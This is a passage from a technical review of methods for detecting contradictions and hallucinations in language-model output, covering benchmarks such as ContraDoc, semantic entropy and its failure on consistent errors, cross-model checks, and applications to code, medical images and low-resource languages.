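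The second version of each sentence was never part of the original text, so the 17.7% measures how often ChatGPT would have written something incompatible at the same point, not how often a reader would have found a contradiction in its answers. This makes the measure closer to SelfCheckGPT than to proofreading. It also describes the ChatGPT of 2023. The much lower error counts for GPT-5's stories come from comparing statements within one text, so the two figures don't measure progress between the models.

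### ContraDoc: contradictions planted in documents

Li, Raheja and Kumar wanted documents whose contradictions a reader could find from the text alone. They had GPT-4 pick statements from news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles and write a contradictory version of each, some with new wording. A program then either inserted the new sentence into the document or replaced the original with it. Replacement creates a contradiction only if the rest of the document still states or implies the original fact.

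Automatic checks removed edits that made the text noticeably less fluent. Two people then checked each remaining document, with the altered sentence and the original statement highlighted. The result was 449 documents with a contradiction (271 made by replacement and 178 by insertion) and 442 without one.

The models of 2023 did little better than chance when asked only whether a document contradicted itself, though GPT-4 could often locate the contradiction. Its yes-or-no answers were right 53.8% of the time, because it answered "yes" for only 8% of the contradictory documents. When it was told that there was a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, it included the planted one in 70.2% of cases, compared with 16% for random choice.

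Llama 2 had the opposite bias. In a version of the test that required both a verdict and evidence, it answered "yes" for nearly every document, and its evidence included the planted sentence in only 14.5% of the contradictory documents it flagged. A yes-or-no score alone would have given it credit for contradictions it hadn't found.

The kind of contradiction affected detection more than its position did. GPT-4's five sentences included the planted one for 88% of numerical conflicts but only 50% of conflicts about a character's emotions. GPT-4 did better when the two conflicting passages were more than four sentences apart (89%) than when they were in one sentence (51%). Li, Raheja and Kumar attribute this difference to the types of contradiction found at each distance. Document length had no consistent effect, but the longest documents had only 2,200 tokens, so this is weak evidence about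 book-length text.

People also struggled with the task, giving the right evidence for 20 of 75 contradictory documents, compared with 26 for GPT-4. That difference is too small to support the paper's conclusion that GPT-4 outperforms people, especially since only one person read each document.

### Extracting the evidence

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, returned to ContraDoc with GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. They proposed a procedure called redact-and-retry:

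1. Ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and, if so, to quote the sentences.
2. Delete the quoted sentences and ask again about what remains.
3. Repeat until the model answers "no".
4. Give the model all the quoted sentences and have it keep those that are truly inconsistent, with a minimum of one.

The table compares their results with the 2023 test that required a verdict and evidence:

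| Judge | Contradictory documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged | Planted sentence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (150 documents) | 36% | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 38% | 6% | 36% |
| GPT-4o, asked once | 76% | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, told to review its answer | 67% | 14% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, redact-and-retry | 76% | 40% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, asked once | 62% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, redact-and-retry | 62% | 25% | 41% |

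GPT-4o located more of the contradictions than GPT-4 had, but it also flagged far more documents that were supposed to be consistent. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and Tan and colleagues used a looser rule for matching quoted sentences. Some of the supposedly consistent stories may contain inconsistencies that their human authors left in.

Redact-and-retry raised the share of documents in which GPT-4o found the planted sentence by 3.5 percentage points and made no real difference with Llama. It took about four extra calls to GPT-4o for each flagged document. Tan and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial, which these results don't support. Having GPT-4o review its own answer was more useful for a user worried about false alarms. This cut false alarms by almost two-thirds, while the share of contradictions located fell by five points. The same instruction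 led Llama to flag only 27% of the contradictory documents.

Their evidence precision scores also understate performance. Evidence precision is the share of quoted sentences that match the answer key, which contains only the planted sentence. The prompt asks for mutually contradictory sentences, so a perfect reply quotes two and scores 50%. On documents that GPT-4o correctly flagged, redact-and-retry scored 38%.

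To test documents with more than one contradiction, Tan and colleagues joined pairs of contradictory ContraDoc documents end to end. They ran GPT-4o several times on each joined document, took a majority vote on whether it contained a contradiction, and pooled the quoted sentences. GPT-4o found both planted sentences in under 5% of the documents and exactly one in about 69%. A model can therefore be right that a document contains a contradiction and still miss many of the contradictions in it.

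The verdicts on these joined documents are less informative, because a program could do well by labeling every long document contradictory. The joined documents, which contain the contradictions, average 76 sentences, while the consistent documents, which the researchers didn't join, average about 37.

### Contradictions among retrieved documents

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The retrieved documents may disagree, for instance because one is out of date. Gokul and colleagues consider checking every pair too slow and costly for a working system, even with 20 documents, so they gave the models the whole set at once.

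They started from Wikipedia passages in HotpotQA and used Claude 3 Sonnet to create three kinds of conflict:

- **Within one document:** the model picked a sentence, reversed it and wrote a paragraph continuing from the reversed sentence. A program added the paragraph to the same document.
- **Between two documents:** the model wrote a contradictory paragraph in the same way, but the program placed it in the set as a separate document, either near the original or far from it.
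- **Among three documents:** the model wrote three new texts on one topic, of which the third was meant to make the first two incompatible.

The four models tested were Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with and without an instruction to think step by step. The best combination, Claude 3 Sonnet with that instruction, was right on 71% of the 1,867 sets. It found 57% of the conflicts, and was correct 95% of the time when it reported one. Since 62.5% of the sets contained a conflict, always reporting one would have been more accurate than six of the eight combinations.

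Accuracy on conflicts within one document ranged from 0.006 to 0.456, whereas the best score on conflicts between two documents was 0.893. The lowest single-document score is due more to the model rarely answering "yes" than to difficulty with single documents. Without the step-by-step instruction, Llama 3.1 8B found about 1% of all conflicts and 2% of those between two documents. The instruction raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy within one document from 0.21 to 0.45 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.33 to 0.03.

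The gap between the two kinds of conflict is still large for the better models. Gokul and colleagues conclude that models compare separate documents more easily than they check one for consistency. The prompt may also explain the gap, because it asked "Do the documents contain conflicting information?", which a model can take as a question about conflicts between documents. *CLASH* reported the reverse pattern on local-government policies, where the judges that received the surrounding clauses found 82% to 94% of contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. The researchers had rewritten each clause they planted in another document to match that document's vocabulary, which probably made those conflicts harder to find. How researchers plant a contradiction may therefore matter more than whether it is within one document or between two.

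The conflicts among three documents are the least reliable part of the data. Human annotators recognised 84 of 100 conflicts of the other two kinds, but only 17 of the 40 three-document conflicts. Gokul and colleagues attribute the misses to subtlety, but some of the generated sets may not conflict at all. In one published example, two documents describe a painter named David C in identical words, and the third says that he devotes himself to a single pursuit, which cannot make the two identical descriptions incompatible. If such sets are common, the scoring penalises models for correctly answering that there is no conflict.

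### Long stories and whole-document reading

Researchers know where planted contradictions are, but these may differ from the ones that models produce. Li, Guo and colleagues looked for contradictions that arise naturally. They gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then used OpenAI's o4-mini to check the stories. It extracted suspicious passages from each story, using separate prompts for plot, characters, setting, factual details and style. It then compared the passages in pairs and recorded a quotation and a reason for each contradiction.

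| Model | Average words per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |

These figures count only the errors o4-mini reported. If it missed half of them, the true rates would be twice as high, and the ranking could change if it missed some models' errors more often than others'. The figures also include shifts in tone and style, which aren't strictly contradictions. In two Qwen3 models, errors tended to occur in passages where next-token probabilities were more spread out, which fits the idea behind repeated sampling.

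The checker combines the two approaches by reading broadly to find candidates, then comparing pairs to decide which are real contradictions. In *CLASH*, a similar two-stage method did far better than asking a model to list the contradictions in a whole document, but that comparison didn't include GPT-5.1, the best judge on those policies.

On this evidence, reading a whole document in one pass does not yet work as well as pairwise checking, though a context window large enough for the entire text avoids truncation. The model still has to find a few conflicting pairs among thousands, and GPT-4o wrongly reported contradictions in 40% of consistent documents, even though these averaged only 37 sentences. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, but there seem to be no published results for them on these tests. In principle, whole-document reading is clearly better suited to finding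 conflicts among three or more statements, but the only benchmark covered here that tests for such conflicts has doubtful labels.

Better tests need long texts that people have read closely, which takes a lot of work. For the Chinese part of *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in summaries of novels, even a team of 16 annotators worked through the 29 books in units of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. One annotator summarised each unit and two others revised the summary.

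## Errors that repeat in every sample

Even if the entailment judge never made a mistake, the method would miss a false answer that the model repeats in every sample. The entropy would be 0, just as it is when the model repeats a correct answer.

### Causes that all samples share

Samples from one model differ only in the random choice of tokens, so a fault in the training data, weights or prompt can affect every sample. Farquhar and colleagues exclude three such cases from their definition of confabulation. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training text. It may reason wrongly in a systematic way. For example, if someone drives out at 40 km/h and back at 60 km/h, the model might always give the average speed as 50 km/h instead of 48. Or its training may have rewarded false statements, for instance because the people who rated its output preferred them. Farquhar and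 colleagues write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". In a blog post about the paper, they add that these mechanisms need different solutions.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time. The chance that all ten samples contain it is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

In another 32% of cases exactly one sample differs, and the counting formula gives only 0.33 nats. A larger sample would be more likely to include the rare alternatives, but it wouldn't expose the error. If the model has only one alternative answer, the true entropy is 0.20 nats, the same as for a question that the model answers correctly 95% of the time.

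### How many errors are consistent

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models make such errors. They took a model's answer at temperature 0. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers entailed each other. They did this for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

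They then tested detectors on four models, with separate test sets for the two kinds of error. These are the average AUROCs over the models and datasets:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the model's hidden states | 0.81 | 0.91 |

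Semantic entropy scores low almost by definition, because self-consistent errors are those on which the samples agree. The other rows are more informative, because those detectors also do worse on self-consistent errors even though they don't compare samples. The probe does best, but it needs labelled answers for training.

The definition is also strict, because an error counts as consistent only if all 15 samples give the same wrong answer. A wrong answer with a probability of 95% appears in all 15 samples only 46% of the time, so many nearly unanimous errors count as inconsistent. An error also counts as inconsistent if the entailment classifier mistakenly judges that one sample differs in meaning from the rest.

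The overall AUROC depends on the mix of errors. If *c* is the share of errors that are self-consistent, and the detector has an AUROC of $A_c$ on those and $A_i$ on the rest, then

$$\text{AUROC}=c\,A_c+(1-c)\,A_i$$

If a model makes 100 self-consistent errors and 300 others, the averages for semantic entropy give an overall AUROC of 0.78. If a larger model makes the same 100 self-consistent errors but only 100 others, the AUROC falls to 0.67. The detector could therefore become less accurate as models improve. This decline isn't inevitable, since Farquhar and colleagues found about the same AUROC for models of 7 and 70 billion parameters.

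### Training that reduces the variety of answers

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that models trained this way often give answers with the same meaning in every sample. Ten samples formed a single meaning cluster on 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 28.5% of questions with the version trained to follow instructions and on 1.0% with the base model.

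When all the sampled answers to each question fall into a single cluster, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every question gets the same score. The model's token probabilities still carried some information on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. Liu also found that token entropy fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after training on examples and 0.78 after training on preferences, about two-thirds of the base model's value.

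How much this harms a detector depends mostly on the wrong answers. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers whose samples all agree, and *r* the same share for right answers. Even if the detector ranked every other pair correctly, its AUROC couldn't exceed

$$1-w+\frac{wr}{2}$$

If 40% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones come with unanimous samples, the limit is 0.68. If those shares are 10% and 60%, it is 0.93. Training that makes only the right answers more uniform would therefore raise the limit, so the share of questions with a single cluster isn't enough to tell how much accuracy a detector loses.

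Liu's comparison may also exaggerate the change in what the models had learned. A base model tends to continue past the answer with unrelated text, which can split equivalent answers into separate clusters. TruthfulQA is an unusually hard case because its questions target misconceptions. All six models in the 2024 semantic entropy experiment had been trained to chat or follow instructions, and the average AUROC was still 0.79. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that such training can make these detectors nearly useless on some kinds of question.

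### Does disagreement measure reliability?

In May 2026, Hoche and colleagues published a position paper titled *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*. A simple argument supports the title's claim without relying on any experiment. A score computed only from the sampled answers must be the same whenever the samples are the same. A model that is right 95% of the time on one question and wrong 95% of the time on another can produce identical patterns of agreement, so the score can't separate the two, even with a better judge or aggregation formula.

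Another position paper from the same month, *Position* (2026), compares uncertainty measures to unsupervised clustering, which groups data without knowing the right labels. It answers two defences of these measures. The first is that they should report a model's belief, so high confidence in a false belief is the correct output. The paper replies that researchers evaluate the measures against correctness labels, which makes sense only if they expect the scores to track the truth. The second defence is that consistency is a good enough proxy for correctness in practice. The paper replies that this proxy fails on stable, confident errors, which are the most dangerous.

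Disagreement between samples can be useful evidence about reliability, even though it doesn't measure reliability directly. Xiao and colleagues found that correct outputs tend to be more consistent on many datasets, and semantic entropy has often distinguished errors from correct answers well above chance. Farquhar and colleagues also claimed only to detect confabulations.

The strength of that evidence depends on how common consistent errors are. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and the samples are unanimous for 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A unanimous answer is then right 90% of the time. If the samples are instead unanimous for 60% of wrong answers, a unanimous answer is right only 82% of the time, barely above the 80% for all answers. The critics are right that users can't tell which case applies from the samples alone. They need a set of similar questions with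 checked answers.

The argument doesn't cover scores that use more than the sampled text. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes one, Semantic Energy, that uses a model's raw token scores before softmax. Softmax keeps only the differences between these scores, so raw scores of 6 and 1 give the same probabilities as 16 and 11. Semantic Energy keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which can differ between two questions even if all the samples agree on both. CoCoA, another score in the same paper, multiplies the model's confidence by the average dissimilarity between its main answer and the samples, so it is 0 when the main answer and all the samples are identical.

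Hidden states may also help detect repeated errors. Liang and colleagues show a small Qwen2.5 model repeating a wrong answer to a maths question while its hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the trained probe's better results.

### When several answers are correct

Samples can also disagree when all of them are correct. If five samples answer "Name a country that borders Germany" with France, Poland, Denmark, Austria and Belgium, the entropy is 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples. A misconception repeated in all five samples has an entropy of 0, so the detector ranks the correct answers as more suspect than the false one. Dong and colleagues describe this as confusing diversity with uncertainty, and *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025) argues that researchers need to account explicitly for ambiguity when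 designing uncertainty measures.

Other questions have one correct answer for each of several readings. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the example "Who won the race?", which doesn't say which race. They propose separating the uncertainty that a clarification would remove from the rest. For one model and *m* equally likely readings of a question, the removable part is

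$$H(\text{all answers})-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}H(\text{answers to reading }k)$$

Suppose a question could refer to either of two races, and the model always gives one name for the first race and another for the second. The total entropy is 0.69 nats, and clarifying the question brings it to 0, so all of it comes from the wording. If the model is instead guessing between two names for a single race, clarifying the question doesn't reduce the entropy. Semantic entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, but a system should ask the user which race they mean in the first case and look up the answer in the second. When several models answer, disagreement between them is a third part of the total entropy.

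Vashurin and colleagues tested this on 1,141 ambiguous and 830 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Total entropy was barely better than chance at telling them apart (AUROC about 0.52), while the part that clarification removes reached 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the models. On questions the researchers had damaged to make them unclear, that part reached 0.77 to 0.79. The entropy that remained after clarification was the best of the three parts for finding wrong answers to familiar kinds of question. Separating the parts is therefore useful, but it is still far from reliable on naturally ambiguous questions.

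### Rephrasing the question

Some errors depend on how the question is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one tested variant of the prompt corrects from errors that none corrects. It calls the uncorrected ones confabulations, which is nearly the reverse of how Farquhar and colleagues use the term. The division depends on which variants the researchers try, since another wording might produce the right answer.

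Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, built a detector on this idea. A language model writes three paraphrases of a question, and a program discards any whose embedding is too close to the original's or too far from it. The model under test then answers each paraphrase eight times, and the program clusters all 24 answers. Tong and colleagues also changed the clustering to combine exact matches, embeddings and entailment, and to reconsider borderline cases afterwards.

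Their results separate the two changes. The AUROCs below are for 500 questions per dataset:

| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy | Rephrasing only | New clustering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passage, Llama3-8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with passage, Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| SQuAD without passage, Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
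| SQuAD without passage, Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

Rephrasing alone helped in three settings and hurt in three. Adding it to the new clustering raised the AUROC by about 0.05 for Qwen3-14B on questions without a passage and made almost no difference elsewhere. Most of the improvement therefore came from the comparison step. The reported results also don't separate consistent errors from other errors, so they provide no direct evidence that rephrasing exposes consistent errors.

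Paraphrasing a question can also make correct answers disagree, because a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning may have a different correct answer. Comparing embeddings doesn't reliably catch such changes, as with the sentences about Darwin and Wallace. But if a model has thoroughly learned a misconception, it will probably repeat it in response to every paraphrase that keeps the original meaning.

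### Comparing different models

A second model may make different errors. SAC³, a 2023 detector by Zhang and colleagues, adds rephrased questions and answers from other models to ordinary resampling. Chejarla reports that each addition caught errors that resampling missed, and in November 2026 measured why such changes help.

The experiment used 6,000 questions from six datasets and eight open models. Each model answered every question at temperature 0. Chejarla then compared that answer with a sample from the same model at temperature 0.8, with its answer to a different prompt, and with the answer of a similar-sized model from another developer. The alternative prompts reversed the order of multiple-choice options, asked for equations before a result, or asked for the key fact behind a short answer. The table shows how often each check repeated the same wrong answer when the original was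 wrong:

| Dataset | Same model, new sample | Same model, different prompt | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 46% | 43% | 32% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 72% | 54% | 44% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 77% | 49% | 41% |
| TriviaQA | 46% | 37% | 22% |
| Natural Questions | 41% | 27% | 19% |

On every dataset, the other model repeated the error least often. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions is probably coincidence, because a question with four options has only three wrong ones. But different models also agree less when the original answer is right. On Natural Questions, the other model confirmed 67% of right answers, while a new sample from the same model confirmed 83%.

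Mixing samples from two models raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.808 to 0.849 with three samples and from 0.829 to 0.846 with ten, so three samples from two models did better than ten from one. Chejarla's own method counts how many checks agree with the original answer. With one different prompt and one other model, it reached 0.852 and cost $0.21 per 1,000 questions, compared with $0.71 for ten samples from one model. Adding a check in which the other model answers the different prompt makes the method resemble SAC³ and raised the AUROC to 0.869. All these scores used the models' stated confidence to break ties.

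Counting agreement with the original answer also uses information that entropy discards. The original was wrong 45% of the time when only one of the two checks agreed with it, and 79% of the time when the checks agreed with each other but not with the original. Entropy is the same in both cases because each has two matching answers and one different answer.

Out of 1,000 questions, the models answered about 236 wrongly. A system that accepted an answer only when all three answers agreed would accept 701, of which 38 would be wrong, or 16% of all errors. It would send the other 299 to a person, including about 100 right answers. Requiring ten samples from one model to agree would let 19% of errors through, so adding the second model and the different prompt catches only a small share of the errors that unanimous resampling misses.

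Tan and colleagues found less overlap between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with Chejarla's higher figures because Tan and colleagues counted only errors that the second model repeated in every sample, whereas Chejarla counted a single matching answer. The Llama model was also much larger, so it probably answered more of the questions correctly.

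*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that when each model's own samples agree, different models disagree with each other more on wrong answers than on right ones. For example, two models may each repeat a different false answer. The paper therefore adds a term for disagreement between models to the usual score, which measures disagreement among one model's samples.

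Tan and colleagues instead fed the first model's answer to the second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined it with a probe trained on the first model. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, the first model's probe scored 0.825, the probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 and the combination scored 0.879, so most of the gain came from using a stronger model. But a second model can add information without being better overall. Adding a probe on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, although that probe alone was slightly less accurate than the first model's.

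None of these methods can detect an error that all the models and prompts share. Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so they can learn the same misconception. Detecting such an error requires evidence from outside the models, such as a reliable document or a person who knows the answer.

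## Application studies: code, images, other languages and medicine

Most experiments on these detectors use short English answers to factual questions. A classifier trained on pairs of English sentences may fail to detect that two outputs agree when the task involves computer code, medical images or answers in Urdu. Researchers have therefore often replaced the comparison step and kept the rest of the detector.

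### Computer code

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they produce the same output for every valid input. Looking similar is a poor guide to equivalence. In Python, changing `>` to `>=` in `sum(x for x in a if x > 0)` doesn't change the total, because adding zeros has no effect. If the program counts the numbers instead of adding them, the same edit changes the result for every list that contains a zero.

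*Functional Entropy* (May 2026) tested detectors on 1,055 Python, 386 Java and 270 SQL problems. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three Gemini 2.5 models each wrote one program per problem by always choosing the most likely token, then ten more at temperature 1. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, and an SQL query if its output matched that of a reference query. These labels avoid most difficulties in grading free text, although a program that passes every test can still contain a bug.

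The usual DeBERTa classifier put all eleven programs in one cluster for over 80% of the Python and SQL problems, so the entropy was 0 whether the programs were right or wrong. A likely reason is that programs for the same problem share many words, which tends to make classifiers predict entailment, but the researchers didn't test this. With text answers of varying length, the same kind of classifier made the opposite mistake and split equivalent answers.

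They replaced the classifier with a prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads two programs and replies "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent". It doesn't run either program. The rest of the method is greedy clustering and the counting formula, applied to the original program and its ten samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five models:

| Language | DeBERTa clusters | Functional entropy | Least certain token |
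|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.63–0.67 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 | 0.62–0.71 |

The first column covers semantic entropy and a related score that counts the clusters. The score in the last column needs only one program and is based on the token where the model spread its probability most evenly over the alternatives. Functional entropy did better than this single-program score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and language, by 0.06 to 0.09 on Python but by much less on Java.

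Part of the problem was the yes-or-no clustering, since the classifier's output still contained some useful information. A score that averages its contradiction probabilities without forming clusters reached 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. On SQL, this score did about as well as the share of samples that Gemini judged equivalent to the original program.

### Checking the code judge by running the programs

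No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so the judge's verdicts are estimates. To check them, the researchers ran the programs for 444 of the Python problems. In 96.1% of the clusters with at least two members, all members produced identical outputs, both for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, and for GPT-4o mini, the least accurate. Including cases with runtime errors, which these figures leave out, lowers the shares to 94.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93.5% for GPT-4o mini.

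The result for GPT-4o mini is better evidence than the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of all the Python problems, and correct programs usually give the same outputs, so even an inaccurate judge would form mostly uniform clusters. GPT-4o mini solved only 51%, so the judge had more chances to put programs that behave differently in the same cluster.

For SQL, the benchmark's software reported only whether each query passed. The queries in a cluster either all passed or all failed in 96.7% of clusters for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93.1% for GPT-4o mini. This is a weak test, because two wrong queries count as agreeing even if they return different rows, and GPT-4o mini got 79% of the SQL problems wrong.

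Wrong splits were more common. Among Python programs with identical outputs, the judge put 10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 18% of GPT-4o mini's outside the largest matching cluster. For correct SQL queries, the shares were 45% and 42%. These are upper limits, since programs that agree on a few tests may differ on other inputs. The researchers argue that such splits only make the score more conservative and don't reduce the AUROC. They base this on the AUROC being high anyway, but a judge with fewer wrong splits might have done better. With a fixed threshold, the splits would also make a system reject more correct programs.

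Shuffling the ten samples typically moved the AUROC within a range of 0.02 to 0.04, though some of this variation comes from randomness in the judge.

Judging the samples cost much less than generating them when the generating model was expensive. Ten extra Python programs from GPT-4o cost 3.6 cents per problem, and judging them cost 0.2 to 1.0 cents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, the samples cost 0.5 cents and judging them cost 0.9 to 5.0 cents. The researchers recommend running the code where good tests and a safe place to run it are available. Functional entropy is more useful when running the code is impractical, for example because a query needs a private database.

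### Questions about images

For questions about pictures, the answers are still text, so either entailment or embeddings can group them. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, compared the two on 451 radiology questions and 500 questions about endoscopy images. Three models, LLaVA-Med, Med-Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL, answered each question once at temperature 0.1 and ten times at temperature 1. Four prompts asked for answers of different lengths. The researchers compared the answers both with and without the question attached, which gives 12 comparisons per prompt. The table counts how often each kind of clustering gave semantic entropy the higher AUROC:

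| Answer requested | Entailment higher | Embeddings higher |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal label, such as "yes" | 5 | 7 |
| Short clinical phrase | 8 | 4 |
| As concise as possible | 10 | 2 |
| One sentence | 12 | 0 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that neither entailment nor embeddings is better overall, but entailment did better in 35 of the 48 comparisons, including all 12 with full sentences, though some of the differences are too small to matter. Embeddings also had an advantage in the test, because the researchers tuned the similarity threshold to maximise the AUROC but did not tune the entailment model. Entailment's lead on full sentences fits the diagnostic pairs by Hoche and colleagues, because a request for one sentence produces many answers with the same structure, which embeddings tend to confuse.

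The results give less support to the paper's conclusion that attaching the question helps with minimal labels, especially for entailment. With entailment clusters and minimal labels, semantic entropy had a slightly higher AUROC without the question in four of six cases. This suggests that including the question can have little benefit when all the answers are to the same question, though it doesn't refute the argument for including it.

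With images, a detector can also vary the input. Gautam and colleagues rotated, shifted and recoloured the pictures slightly, added noise, and collected ten more answers. A score called vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE) combines the cluster probabilities *p* for the original image with the probabilities *q* for the distorted versions:

$$\text{VASE}=H\bigl(\text{softmax}(p+(p-q))\bigr)$$

where *H* is the entropy. Suppose the answers to the original image split 0.8 to 0.2 between two meanings. If the distorted images give the same split, the score is 0.65. If they give 0.4 to 0.6, it is 0.50. The answers thus look less suspect when distortion changes them. This makes sense if the aim is to catch a model that ignores the picture and answers from the question alone. It is harder to reconcile with the paper's own explanation, in which reliable answers stay the same under small distortions.

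VASE often did best, but not always. For Qwen2.5-VL on endoscopy, it scored 0.891 with embeddings, compared with 0.876 for semantic entropy. For LLaVA-Med on radiology, using entailment clusters with the question attached and the same prompt, it scored 0.725, compared with 0.753 for semantic entropy. A language model, Qwen3-30B, decided which answers were wrong by comparing them with the reference answers, so its mistakes also affect the scores.

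### Languages with little training text

SNLI and MNLI are in English, so a classifier trained only on them may be unreliable for answers in Bengali or Urdu. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) instead grouped answers with LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, explaining only that it is "language-agnostic". They put two answers in the same cluster if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.75, a threshold that native speakers helped to choose. They didn't compare LaBSE with an entailment model, even in English, so their experiment doesn't show how much the replacement affected accuracy.

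They used English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, with four Mistral and Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three sets of about 2,500 questions asked for capitals, countries and official languages. GPT-4o mini translated these from English, and about 90% of a sample of 600 translations were correct. The models also answered multiple-choice questions in every language except Urdu. For each question, they gave one answer at temperature 0 and 20 at temperature 1. SelfCheckGPT ran in its word-counting version, which needs no judge. A third detector was a probe trained on the model's internal attention outputs. These are the averages for the questions about capitals:

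| Language | Correct answers | Semantic entropy, AUROC | SelfCheckGPT, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| German | 64% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors lose much less performance than the models do. They divide the drop in model accuracy by the drop in detector AUROC. For semantic entropy in Urdu, these drops are 51 and 12 points. But an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.21 above chance to 0.09 above it, a loss of 57%, while accuracy fell by 66%, so by this measure the detector lost nearly as much as the models.

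The other two sets support their conclusion better. For official languages, accuracy fell from 81% in English to between 31% and 41% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but semantic entropy stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. For countries, semantic entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

Incorrect labels may explain part of the larger drop on capitals. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer letter for letter, but names can have several spellings in another script. One model correctly named Vandalia as the seat of Fayette County, Illinois, but got no credit because it spelled the name differently from the Hindi reference. A person checked 50 answers about capitals in each language and found that the automatic label was right for 90% in English and 80% to 82% in the other four languages. Labels for answers about countries were right for at least 90% in every language.

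The probe did best on average, but it needed labelled answers in the language being tested. Its AUROC for Urdu capitals was 0.52 when the researchers trained it only on English answers and 0.70 when they trained it on Urdu. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT need no such training, which is an advantage where labelled data are scarce.

### Clinical questions and reports

Gautam and colleagues report some of the most direct medical results. With entailment clusters and the prompt for concise answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 on radiology and 0.61 to 0.88 on endoscopy, depending mostly on the model. A hospital that switched models could therefore get a much weaker detector. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* applies the counting formula to the same problem, and this formula also works with commercial image models.

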